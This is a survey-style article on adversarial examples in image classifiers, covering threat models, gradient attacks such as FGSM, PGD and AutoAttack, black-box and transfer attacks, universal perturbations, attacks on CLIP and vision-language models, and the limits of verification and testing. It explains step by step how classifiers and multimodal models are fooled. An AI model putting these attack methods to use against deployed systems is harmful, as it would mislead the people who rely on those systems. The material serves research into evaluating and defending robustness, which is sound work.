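# Adversarial examples as blind spots in image classifiers, and why testing cannot remove them all

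## What an adversarial example is, and what it means to test an image classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong, though a person would still give it the original label. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a school bus may label it "ostrich" after changes to the pixels that hardly anyone would notice. Such failures matter for security, and they also show that a classifier can be highly accurate on ordinary pictures and still get almost identical ones wrong. A blind spot is a set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong even though it handles very similar inputs correctly.

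Many people who work on adversarial examples believe that testing, extra training data and mathematical proof cannot remove every blind spot. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "remove" and "cannot" mean, and defining those words first requires some technical concepts.

### From pixels to class scores

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it is stored as 1,024 bytes for the red values, then 1,024 for the green and 1,024 for the blue. Each byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255, so a picture is 3,072 numbers. This count is the input dimension, n. Researchers usually divide each number by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

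A picture's 3,072 pixel values fix a point in a space with 3,072 axes, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Two pictures with nearly the same pixel values are close together in that space. But two photographs of one dog from different angles may be far apart, even though they look alike to a person.

A classifier is a function that takes such a point and returns one score per class. For each class, the simplest kind multiplies each pixel value by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. A lecture slide from Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, works through an example with a four-pixel picture whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the bias is 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. The same arithmetic gives −96.8 for "cat" and 60.75 for "ship" (the slide gives 61.95,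 which leaves out the bias). The classifier outputs the class with the highest score, which is "dog".

A deep neural network repeats this step many times. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of proofs about networks, describes the standard type as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds biases. The network then replaces every negative result with zero and passes the list to the next layer, until the last layer produces the class scores. Training adjusts the weights until the scores are right on labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 supplies 50,000 labelled pictures for training and another 10,000 for testing.

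The decision boundary is the set of points where the network's top two scores tie, such as where the region it labels "dog" meets the region it labels "cat". The boundary between two classes is flat for the four-pixel classifier, but it can fold in complicated ways for a deep network. An adversarial example lies across the boundary from a picture that the network labels correctly, although a person sees the same subject in both.

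### How much the attacker may change

The perturbation budget, epsilon, sets how large a change can be and still count as "slight". Researchers measure the size of the change with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

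*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of classifiers built to resist attack. For CIFAR-10 it took two budgets from earlier work, 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. The L-infinity budget lets an attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 steps out of 255, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The L2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by half its range, which the L-infinity budget forbids. But changing every value by the full 8 steps gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Resistance under one norm therefore does not guarantee resistance under the other.

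The budget is one part of a threat model, the statement of what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. Knowledge ranges from "white-box" access, where the attacker knows every weight, to "black-box" access, where the attacker can at most submit images and read the output. Evaluators mostly assume white-box access, following an old security rule that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the picture of the dog with one of a cat. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that success rates under different threat models do not measure the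 same risk, so they should not be ranked against each other.

Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers don't keep their changes within the standard norm budgets, but they think a classifier that fails within those budgets would almost certainly fail under realistic attacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors spotted nearly all the altered pictures that RobustBench's standard attack produced. That is a fair point about practical danger, but it matters less for the existence of blind spots, since a picture that sets off a detector can still be one that a person reads correctly and the classifier doesn't.

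Once a threat model specifies the allowed changes to an image, we can distinguish three kinds of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every allowed change. Certified accuracy is the share for which someone has proved that the classifier's label stays correct under every allowed change.

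Researchers want to know a classifier's robust accuracy, but in general they can't compute it exactly. Croce and colleagues point out that the computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so every known exact method becomes impractically slow on the worst cases as the problem grows. Researchers instead use attacks to find an upper bound and proofs to find a lower bound. Attacks give only an upper bound because a stronger attack may succeed on images where earlier ones failed. The top CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard in 2021 had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of at most 66.56% at 8/255, a figure that better attacks could only lower.

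Even if robust accuracy were measured exactly, a score of 100% on CIFAR-10 would cover only the 10,000 test pictures and the slightly altered versions of them that the test allows.

### The discovery in 2013

Two groups from different research backgrounds found the effect within months of each other. The first came from computer security, where people had studied attacks on learning systems for years; *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, mentions a workshop on the subject as early as 2007. This group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, presented *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* at a conference in Prague in September 2013. The paper described a way to fool a classifier by using its own gradient, which points in the direction that raises the classifier's score fastest. The attack moves the input in small steps the opposite way to lower the score.

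Their demonstration used a linear classifier trained on 100 handwritten digits, each an image of 28 × 28 grey pixels. They changed a "3" in small steps, by up to 5,000 grey levels in total across the 784 pixels, and the classifier labelled it a "7". The altered digit only weakly resembled a 7. On a more practical task, detecting malicious PDF files, adding 5 to 10 keywords was enough to get past a linear classifier almost every time.

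Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions of the network's score, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stalls. When they added a term that pulled the search towards examples of harmless files, the attack worked far better, so the apparent resistance had come from the search method. They also used "blind spots" in a narrower sense, to mean regions that a classifier treats as legitimate even though they contain hardly any data.

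Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in the second paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to a picture, measured by L2 distance, that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They reported that for every network and every sample they tried, they found an altered picture that a person could hardly tell from the original. In the paper's illustration, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. For AlexNet, the network that had recently made deep learning famous in image recognition, the average distortion over 64 randomly chosen pictures was 0.0065. This is the square root of the average squared change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and equals less than 2 steps out of 255.

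Two small networks trained on handwritten digits misread only about 1.6% of clean test digits. Adversarial distortions averaging 0.058 for one network and 0.065 for the other (15 to 17 steps out of 255) cut their accuracy on the training digits from 100% to zero. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in either network. Noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half still got the right label. So the direction of the change mattered far more than its size, and someone who tested these networks by adding noise would have missed this weakness.

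Szegedy and colleagues also tested the altered digits on networks other than the one they had attacked. The error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks. They call this "a relatively large fraction", which seems too strong for the lower end. Still, between the two small networks the rate was 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other, while the larger random noise had caused no errors. Some of the weakness evidently comes from the data and the way networks learn from it.

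They concluded that networks have "intrinsic blind spots", but they still had to explain why a network does so well on test pictures if nearly every picture has a close neighbor that the network misclassifies. They conjectured that adversarial examples are extremely improbable, so a test set rarely or never contains one, and yet *dense*, like the rational numbers, so one lies near virtually every test picture. Every interval on the number line contains fractions, but a number picked at random from the line has probability zero of being one.

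The comparison with the rational numbers fails if taken literally, because a network's scores change continuously with its input. If the dog score leads every other score by a margin m, and that lead can shrink by at most L for each unit of distance, then no change smaller than m/L can overturn the label. Each picture that the network gets right therefore has a safe zone around it, perhaps a tiny one, and by the same reasoning each error sits inside a small zone of errors, leaving exact ties aside. Rational numbers have no such zones, because there are irrational numbers arbitrarily close to each one. Szegedy and colleagues themselves made the closely related observation that a small enough L, the network's Lipschitz constant, rules out nearby adversarial examples.

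A weaker claim survives, that failures lie close to almost every ordinary picture but are so improbable that ordinary sampling misses them. The experiments support the claim about closeness for undefended networks of that period. The claim about probability was a guess, and the researchers admitted that they didn't know how often such inputs occur.

### Testing, generating data and proving

Someone who wants to remove a classifier's blind spots can run inputs through it and check the results, train it on more inputs, or prove that a property holds for a whole region of inputs.

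Testing means running inputs through the network, and an attack is a form of testing in which each result guides the choice of the next input. Plain random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. To guarantee by testing alone that no failure remains, a tester would have to try every allowed image. At 8/255 each value has up to 17 possible settings, so there are up to 17 to the power of 3,072 allowed images around a single CIFAR-10 picture, a number with almost 3,800 digits. To repair a failure, the developer must change the network, and the earlier test results then describe only the old version.

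Data generation is an attempt to repair the network by training it on altered pictures, or on synthetic ones from a generative model or a simulator. A training set can hold only a tiny fraction of the possible images, so the network would also have to classify the rest correctly. In an early attempt, Szegedy and colleagues kept mixing fresh adversarial examples into the training digits, and the test error fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a similar network trained without them. But that error was measured on unaltered digits, and a network can improve on those while keeping most of its blind spots.

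Verification replaces the search with a proof. Li and colleagues define the task as finding the smallest lead that the correct class has over a given rival among all images within the budget. If that lead is above zero for every rival, no image within the budget changes the label, including images no attacker has thought of yet. "Complete" methods always determine whether this holds. "Incomplete" methods are faster but sometimes fail to certify an image that is safe. To exclude every blind spot, the proofs would have to cover the region around every image the classifier might receive, including every alteration a person would ignore. A small norm budget does not capture alterations such as a slight rotation or a change of light. Like testing, verification does not repair the network.

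All of this has to be done while keeping the classifier accurate. A program that outputs "cat" for every picture is easy to prove robust, because no alteration changes its answer. But on CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the test images are cats, its clean, robust and certified accuracy are all 10%.

### What "cannot remove all" can mean

The sentence "no method can remove every blind spot" may mean that removing them all is impossible, that it is impractical, or that no method has done it yet. People switch between these meanings too often.

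A claim of impossibility needs a theorem, and the theorem holds only if its assumptions do. Zhang and Sun (2024) offer one in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. The Bayes error is the error that even the best possible classifier must make, because some inputs could belong to more than one class. They argue that requiring one label across a whole region raises this error, and for CIFAR-10 they calculate a ceiling of 67.49% on certified accuracy. Published methods had risen from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. If the ceiling is right, no training method can exceed it for that data and threat model. But it depends on an estimate of how the classes overlap among possible pictures, which nobody can observe directly. Krizhevsky describes the ten classes as completely mutually exclusive, which is true of cars and trucks themselves but perhaps less true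 of blurry 32-pixel pictures of them.

A claim about how much computation a task takes needs a count or a result about computing time. Complete verification is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues note, and it doesn't scale to networks of the usual size. The NP-completeness result concerns worst cases and methods that must work for any network. Complete verification does work for small networks, and it may also work for networks trained to be easy to verify. Better computers and algorithms also shorten computing time, but they can't overturn a sound impossibility theorem.

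A record of attempts is enough to support the claim that nobody has yet built a complete defence against adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect. Bruce Draper, then in charge of a US defence research programme on the problem, told Communications of the ACM that "there may be no silver bullet", and in the same article Biggio called theoretical guarantees of how long a system can hold out "very far from what we have". These are informed judgements about the state of the field. A long run of failures makes the next success less likely, but it can't show that success is impossible, and a single defence with a sound proof would make the claim false.

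## Attack experiments: how a small change that fools a classifier is found

To change the label a classifier gives an image, an attacker must choose how much to alter each of several thousand pixel values, keeping each change within a small limit. For a linear classifier, the attacker can calculate the best changes exactly. Most standard attacks on deep networks extend that calculation.

### The worst change to a linear classifier

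Take a classifier with two classes and a single score, w·x + b. Here w·x is the sum of the pixel values x, each multiplied by its weight in w, and b is the bias. A score above zero means "dog" and a score below zero means "cat". The attacker adds a change η to a picture of a dog and may alter each value by at most ε. The new score is

w·(x + η) + b = (w·x + b) + w·η

so the attacker only has to make w·η as negative as possible. That sum has one term for each pixel value, and the attacker can choose each term separately. Where the weight is positive, the best choice is to lower the pixel value by the full ε, and where the weight is negative, to raise it by ε. Either way the score falls by ε times the size of the weight. Over the whole picture it falls by

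ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

and no allowed change can lower it further.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture has a score of 0.5 and each of the 3,072 weights has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314, each pixel value can lower the score by 0.000314, which is less than a thousandth of the starting score. But 3,072 such contributions add up to 0.96. The score drops to −0.46, and the dog becomes a cat. (This ignores pixels that are already almost black or white and can't move the full distance.)

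Under the usual L2 budget of 0.5, the best change is proportional to the weights. It moves the score by 0.28, which is 0.5 times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. So the same classifier, on the same picture, can be fooled under one standard budget but not the other.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this calculation to argue that blind spots don't need an unusual cause. If the weights have average size m, the worst change moves the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixel values n even though no single value changes by more than ε. In the example above, a picture with fewer than about 1,600 values would have kept its label. They tested the calculation on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary digits, and 99% of them after the worst change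 with ε set to 0.25. That limit, a quarter of the full range, is very large by current standards. They defended it by arguing that each pixel in these images is practically either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily.

The argument from dimension is incomplete, because more pixel values make a classifier easier to fool only if the scores of ordinary pictures don't grow at the same rate. If a picture with ten times as many values also had ten times the score, the attacker would be no better off. The formula gives how far an attacker can move a score, but not how far the score has to move, which depends on the data and the training.

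### One step along the gradient

A deep network doesn't have a single list of weights that an attacker could read off. It does have a gradient at every picture, and the gradient can play the part of w. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The loss J measures how badly the scores of a network with weights θ fit the correct label y for the picture x. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises.

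The attacker first runs the picture through the network and computes the loss. Then the attacker works backwards through the layers, as in normal training, and gets all 3,072 entries of the gradient in one pass. The attacker uses only the sign of each entry, adding ε to the pixel value where the sign is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative, then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. This takes far less computation than the search that Szegedy and colleagues had used a year earlier. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for a chosen wrong label, and had to adjust the weighting until the label flipped.

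The published error rates describe small networks of a kind no longer in use. With ε at 0.25, a "maxout" network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A linear classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, a maxout network got 87.15% wrong with ε at 0.1, but the researchers had rescaled the pictures first, so this ε isn't directly comparable with 8/255. In one example, they also fooled GoogLeNet, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by changing each value by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

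Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption. A network that replaces negative results with zero is exactly linear inside each of a huge number of small regions, but its slope changes from one region to the next. The line from the original image to the adversarial one crossed many of these regions, and crossed them more densely than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. The result does rule out exact linearity over that distance, but the attack can succeed with much less, because the signs computed at the original image only have to stay correct for enough of the pixel values along the way.

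### Many small steps

If the slope keeps changing, it makes sense to take a small step, compute the gradient again and take another. This is projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated it as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. In the notation used above, the update is

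xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where xᵗ is the picture after t steps and α is the size of a step. Π is the projection, which moves any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value.

Suppose a red value starts at 120, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the value goes down to 126. Attackers often begin at a random point within the budget instead of at the original picture, and they repeat the search from several starting points.

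The search moves towards higher loss and can get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the highest. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five pictures from the standard digit and CIFAR-10 test sets and ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher losses, but acknowledged that an isolated higher maximum could exist.

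The peaks were about as far apart as random points within the budget would be. This makes it harder to repair a network one example at a time, because the loss can be high at many separate places around a single picture, and correcting the label at one of them may not affect the others.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Anyone can check a successful attack by running the altered picture through the network. A failed attack may mean that no adversarial example exists within the allowed amount of change, or that the search missed one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of the misses of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, to the choice of step size and loss function.

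PGD can fail because of its fixed step size, which strongly affects the result and which evaluators have to guess. It can also fail because of its loss. Attackers usually reuse the cross-entropy loss from training, and its gradient shrinks towards zero when the network is very confident. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 wouldn't change any labels, but it could shrink the gradient so far that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence where nearly every entry of the gradient vanished this way, so PGD worked poorly. When they divided the scores by a constant, which also changed no labels, the same attack worked much better. Researchers call this gradient masking, and the flat regions that stalled the attacks of Biggio and colleagues in 2013 were an early case of it.

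Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, the battery of attacks behind RobustBench's figures. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the evaluator has nothing to tune:

- PGD with cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size. The step starts at twice ε, and the program halves it at a checkpoint if, for example, fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss. The search then resumes from the best point so far.
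- The same search with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and submits up to 5,000 altered pictures.

The new loss divides one difference between class scores by another. In its basic form it is

−(z_y − z_rival) / (z₁ − z₃)

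where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_rival is the highest score among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ratio as it was, which removes that way of hiding the gradient. On 43 defended networks the loss mattered more than the step size. The best version of plain PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. The automatic step size lowered this only to 54.00%, and the two changes together lowered it to 48.53%.

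A decent attack can still make a classifier look more robust than it is. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for eleven defended ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, on 1,000 pictures with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy was between 2.3 and 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD. For the classifier with the largest gap, accuracy was 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, which means AutoAttack fooled it on about 60 more pictures.

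In *Square Attack* (2019), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues report a far larger gap. They took a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity changes and attacked it with an L2 budget of 2.5. PGD left an accuracy of 69.2% with one random start, 51.3% with ten, and 36.0% with a hundred. A single run of Square Attack left 2.4%. An evaluator who stopped after a hundred PGD starts would have reported that the network was fairly robust, although it had almost no robustness under that budget.

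AutoAttack can miss things too, and Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test. A failed attack can still count as evidence, though not proof, particularly when unrelated methods agree. On the same digit classifier, under an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the best attack with full access to the network had left 88.13% accuracy and Square Attack left 88.25%. When two searches that work on different principles give almost the same accuracy, the true figure may well be close to it. But Square Attack also lowered the best known bound for a second robust digit classifier, from 93.33% to 92.58%, after other researchers had spent a lot of effort on it.

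### Attackers who see only the output

In Square Attack, the attacker submits pictures and reads the class scores that come back, without needing the network's weights. The first submission covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each stripe's colour by the full budget in a random direction. The attacker then repeatedly picks a square at a random position and gives it a new random colour shift. The attacker keeps the square if it reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, and otherwise discards it. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

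Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on three normally trained ImageNet networks, with 1,000 pictures, a budget of 0.05 (about 13 steps out of 255) and at most 10,000 submissions per picture. The attack failed on 0.3% of the pictures for Inception v3 and on 0.0% for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The average number of submissions was 197 for Inception v3, 73 for ResNet-50 and 31 for VGG-16. The median for VGG-16 was one, so the random stripes alone were enough for at least half of the pictures. Hiding a network's weights evidently gives little protection if the attacker can still see its scores.

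An older approach works even when the attacker sees only the target's labels. The attacker trains a substitute network, finds adversarial examples for it, and counts on them to fool the target as well. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes training substitutes with eight hidden layers and over 100,000 weights from the target's answers to 2,000 queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reports attacks on commercial classification services with 800 queries each. Amazon's system misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's 88.94%. Those services are a decade old, but the method doesn't depend on their details.

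The attack depends on transfer, which Szegedy and colleagues had found even between networks trained on separate halves of the same digit collection. A natural explanation is that networks trained for the same task end up with similar gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* offers some support for this, reporting that substitutes whose examples transferred poorly also had gradients whose signs agreed less often with the target's. This is only a correlation, and the paper presents gradient similarity as a possible explanation.

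Attacks also do not always transfer from one model to another. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) examined artificial networks that neuroscientists use as models of the brain. Under an L-infinity budget, changes made for one model generally had no effect on the others. Changes made for models defended against attack did transfer reliably, once the researchers allowed them to be large enough to have a set effect on the model they were made for. A defended network may therefore be a better source of transferable attacks than an undefended one, at least among models of this kind.

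### One change for many pictures

In the attacks so far, the attacker computes a new change for every picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change that fools a network on most pictures. Their method starts with a change v of zero and goes through a collection of pictures one at a time. If adding v already alters a picture's label, the method moves on. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra push that would take the picture across the decision boundary, adds this to v, and projects v back into the budget. The method repeats these passes until v fools the network on a large enough share of the collection.

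They computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 10 steps out of 255, and tested it on 50,000 other pictures. Across six networks, v changed the labels of between 77.8% (VGG-19) and 93.7% (VGG-F) of the test pictures, including some that were already labelled wrongly. For GoogLeNet, a change computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, still altered the labels of more than 30%.

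Each of the six changes also worked on the networks it had not been computed for, altering between 39.2% and 74.0% of their labels. The one computed for VGG-19 altered more than half of the labels on every network. An attacker can therefore prepare a single pattern in advance and add it to pictures taken later, to attack a network whose weights the attacker has never seen.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues infer that the decision boundaries near different pictures have a shared geometry, since otherwise a change in one direction couldn't cross so many of them. They tried to repair this weakness in VGG-F by training it further on pictures that carried ten different universal changes. They then computed a new universal change for the retrained network, and it still altered 76.2% of the labels, compared with 93.7% before the retraining.

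### Undefended models in 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments are old, and image models have improved a lot since. Many current systems use a vision-language encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's list with the list for a caption for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and measures how closely they match. An attacker can compute gradients through this comparison just as with an ordinary classifier.

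Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, attacked one of the smaller versions of CLIP with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 1/255, so no pixel value could change by more than 1 on the 0–255 scale. Accuracy fell from 59.13% to 1.48% on ImageNet, and from 64.90% to 7.21% on average over 15 collections of pictures. On STL10, a collection with ten classes, the model still labelled 38.50% of the pictures correctly. Accuracy dropped to 10.56% on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes, so having few classes doesn't explain the STL10 result. Larger budgets seem to eliminate the remaining accuracy. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), which used 1,000 pictures from each of its collections, found no robustness in the original CLIP at 2/255 or 4/255.

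Other kinds of model do no better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack reduced accuracy to below 10% for nearly all the models without special training. Its main comparison uses a weaker set of attacks, partly because AutoAttack left too little difference between the models. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes DINOv2, a widely used model that learns from unlabelled pictures, as extremely vulnerable even to attacks that ignore labels and disrupt the model's internal description of the picture.

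Systems that answer questions about pictures also have this weakness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision with PGD, and both lost accuracy. Llama lost less but started from a lower level. All of these models have public weights, which makes them convenient to attack, and none of the four newest experiments tested the largest commercial systems of 2026. At least for open models, ten years of progress in accuracy on ordinary pictures hasn't brought resistance to attack.

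### What a success rate counts

For undefended networks, the attack experiments are strong evidence that a small change to almost any picture can cause an error. Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on practically all of its test pictures, and CLIP kept the right label on fewer than 2% of ImageNet pictures at the smallest possible budget. The evidence is weaker for defended networks, because the eleven classifiers from RobustBench still labelled between 38.8% and 53.6% of the pictures correctly under AutoAttack, and the attacks alone cannot show whether adversarial examples exist for those pictures.

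An attack's success rate is the share of pictures for which it finds a change that fools the classifier. This can be very different from the share of images near a picture that the classifier gets wrong. In the linear example, the worst change is certain to flip the label. But if each value moved up or down by the full 8 steps at random, the ups and downs would nearly cancel, and the chance of a flip would be less than 1 in 10¹⁷⁹.

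In real networks, some patterned changes cause errors often even though nobody has fitted them to the picture. Random stripes, for example, fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the pictures at the first attempt. The error rate therefore depends on which kinds of change are sampled, and a camera in ordinary use produces glare, blur and compression marks that resemble neither independent noise nor an attack. Attack experiments can't measure how often errors occur in ordinary use, because the attacker picks each input because the network misclassifies it.

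## Sampled and exhaustive tests: what running more images can establish

An attack that finds an error doesn't show how common errors are, and a classifier may be unsafe even if an attack fails. A tester can try to learn both how often the classifier errs and whether it is safe by running many more images through it and checking every label. An exhaustive test, which includes every possible image, finds every blind spot. A test on a random sample of images estimates how often the classifier errs on images of that kind.

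### How many images there are

There are 256³⁰⁷² possible CIFAR-10 images, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸. Testing only the images close to a given one helps little, because 17³⁰⁷² images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, differ from it by at most 8 grey levels in each value. Even if each value can change by only one grey level, it has three possible settings, which gives about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images.

Faster computers barely change this. A small network can process about two million inputs per second on a single processor core. At that speed, trying every setting of 11 of the 3,072 values, with the others fixed, would take about six months. Twelve values would take more than eight years, and each further value multiplies the time by 17. A computer a billion times faster could cover only seven more values in the same time.

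### Who supplies the right answer

Even with unlimited computing power, a tester would need to know the correct label for every image. Butler and Finelli point out in the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing a program often takes much longer than running it, because the tester must also judge whether each answer is correct.

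Researchers usually avoid this problem by staying close to pictures that already have labels. If a person has labelled a photograph "dog", researchers assume that every image within 8 grey levels of it also shows a dog. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, accept this assumption for small enough changes but call the usual neighbourhoods "somewhat arbitrary". The full set of images that should keep the label is presumably larger, with an irregular shape that is hard to specify. They add that nobody can list all the natural pictures whose neighbourhoods would need testing, because the list would have to include future photographs.

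Images very different from any photograph often have no right label. Nearly all of the 10⁷³⁹⁸ images look like coloured static, and people would disagree about many of those between static and a recognisable dog. The tester would therefore need a rule for which images count before starting an exhaustive test. A program that applied such a rule and always gave the right label would solve this labelling problem, but it could also replace the classifier.

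### Where enumeration works

Aircraft collision avoidance is one area where the inputs are few and the right answers are available. ACAS Xu, a system under development for unmanned aircraft, takes seven inputs, such as the distance, direction and speed of an approaching aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". Engineers computed a two-gigabyte table that scores each advisory in each situation. The table is too big for practical flight control systems, so they trained 45 small networks to approximate it in 2.4 megabytes.

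Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, put a rounding step in front of such a network. This step moves every sensor reading to the nearest point on the table's grid, so the network receives only grid points. The original training data weren't public, and they trained two networks on tables from a modified open-source system. Each network handles one previous advisory and one value for the time until the aircraft reach the same height. The other five inputs have 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 possible combinations. Running all of them took 0.384 seconds for the smaller network and 0.866 seconds for the larger one.

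This test leaves no statistical uncertainty. The smaller network chose the same advisory as the table at 96.87% of the points, and the larger network at 98.54%. That leaves about 27,000 and 12,600 disagreements respectively, and a tester could list all of them. One safety rule covers only 60 points, and checking those took 0.002 seconds. ReluVal, a program that analyses a network's internal calculations, took 171 seconds to check the same rule on the larger network, but its check was harder because it also covered unrounded readings.

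Even if every advisory agrees with the table, the aircraft may still collide, because each turn changes the next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore tested whole sequences of advisories. They generously assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to each advisory, and an intruder flying in a straight line. They divided all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each group one second at a time. At every step, they ran the networks on the rounded states that could have come before, to find the states in which the networks would have given the advisory leading to the collision.

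Bak and Tran usually found a path to a near-collision in less than a minute, then replayed it without rounding to confirm that the original system also failed. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. When they restricted the speed of the aircraft using the system to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. This proves that the rounded system is safe under their assumptions, but the proof doesn't extend to the unrounded system.

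Jia and Rinard recommend enumeration for networks with few inputs, where rounding is accurate enough and the grid is small enough to search. Bak and Tran think it could be attractive for certifying safety-critical systems, but they also say it can only work with a small number of inputs. Neither pair proposes it for photographs. Even if the pixel values were rounded so that each of the 3,072 was either fully on or fully off, there would still be about 10⁹²⁵ images, too many to enumerate.

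### Three divided by N

If a tester can't run every image, the next option is a random sample. Suppose the classifier gets a share p of images wrong. The chance that N independent draws contain no error is

(1 − p)ᴺ

which is the formula Butler and Finelli use for software. After a run with no errors, the tester wants to know how large p could still be. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If p were larger than that, a run without errors would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. In this sense the tester can be 95% confident that p is no more than 3/N.

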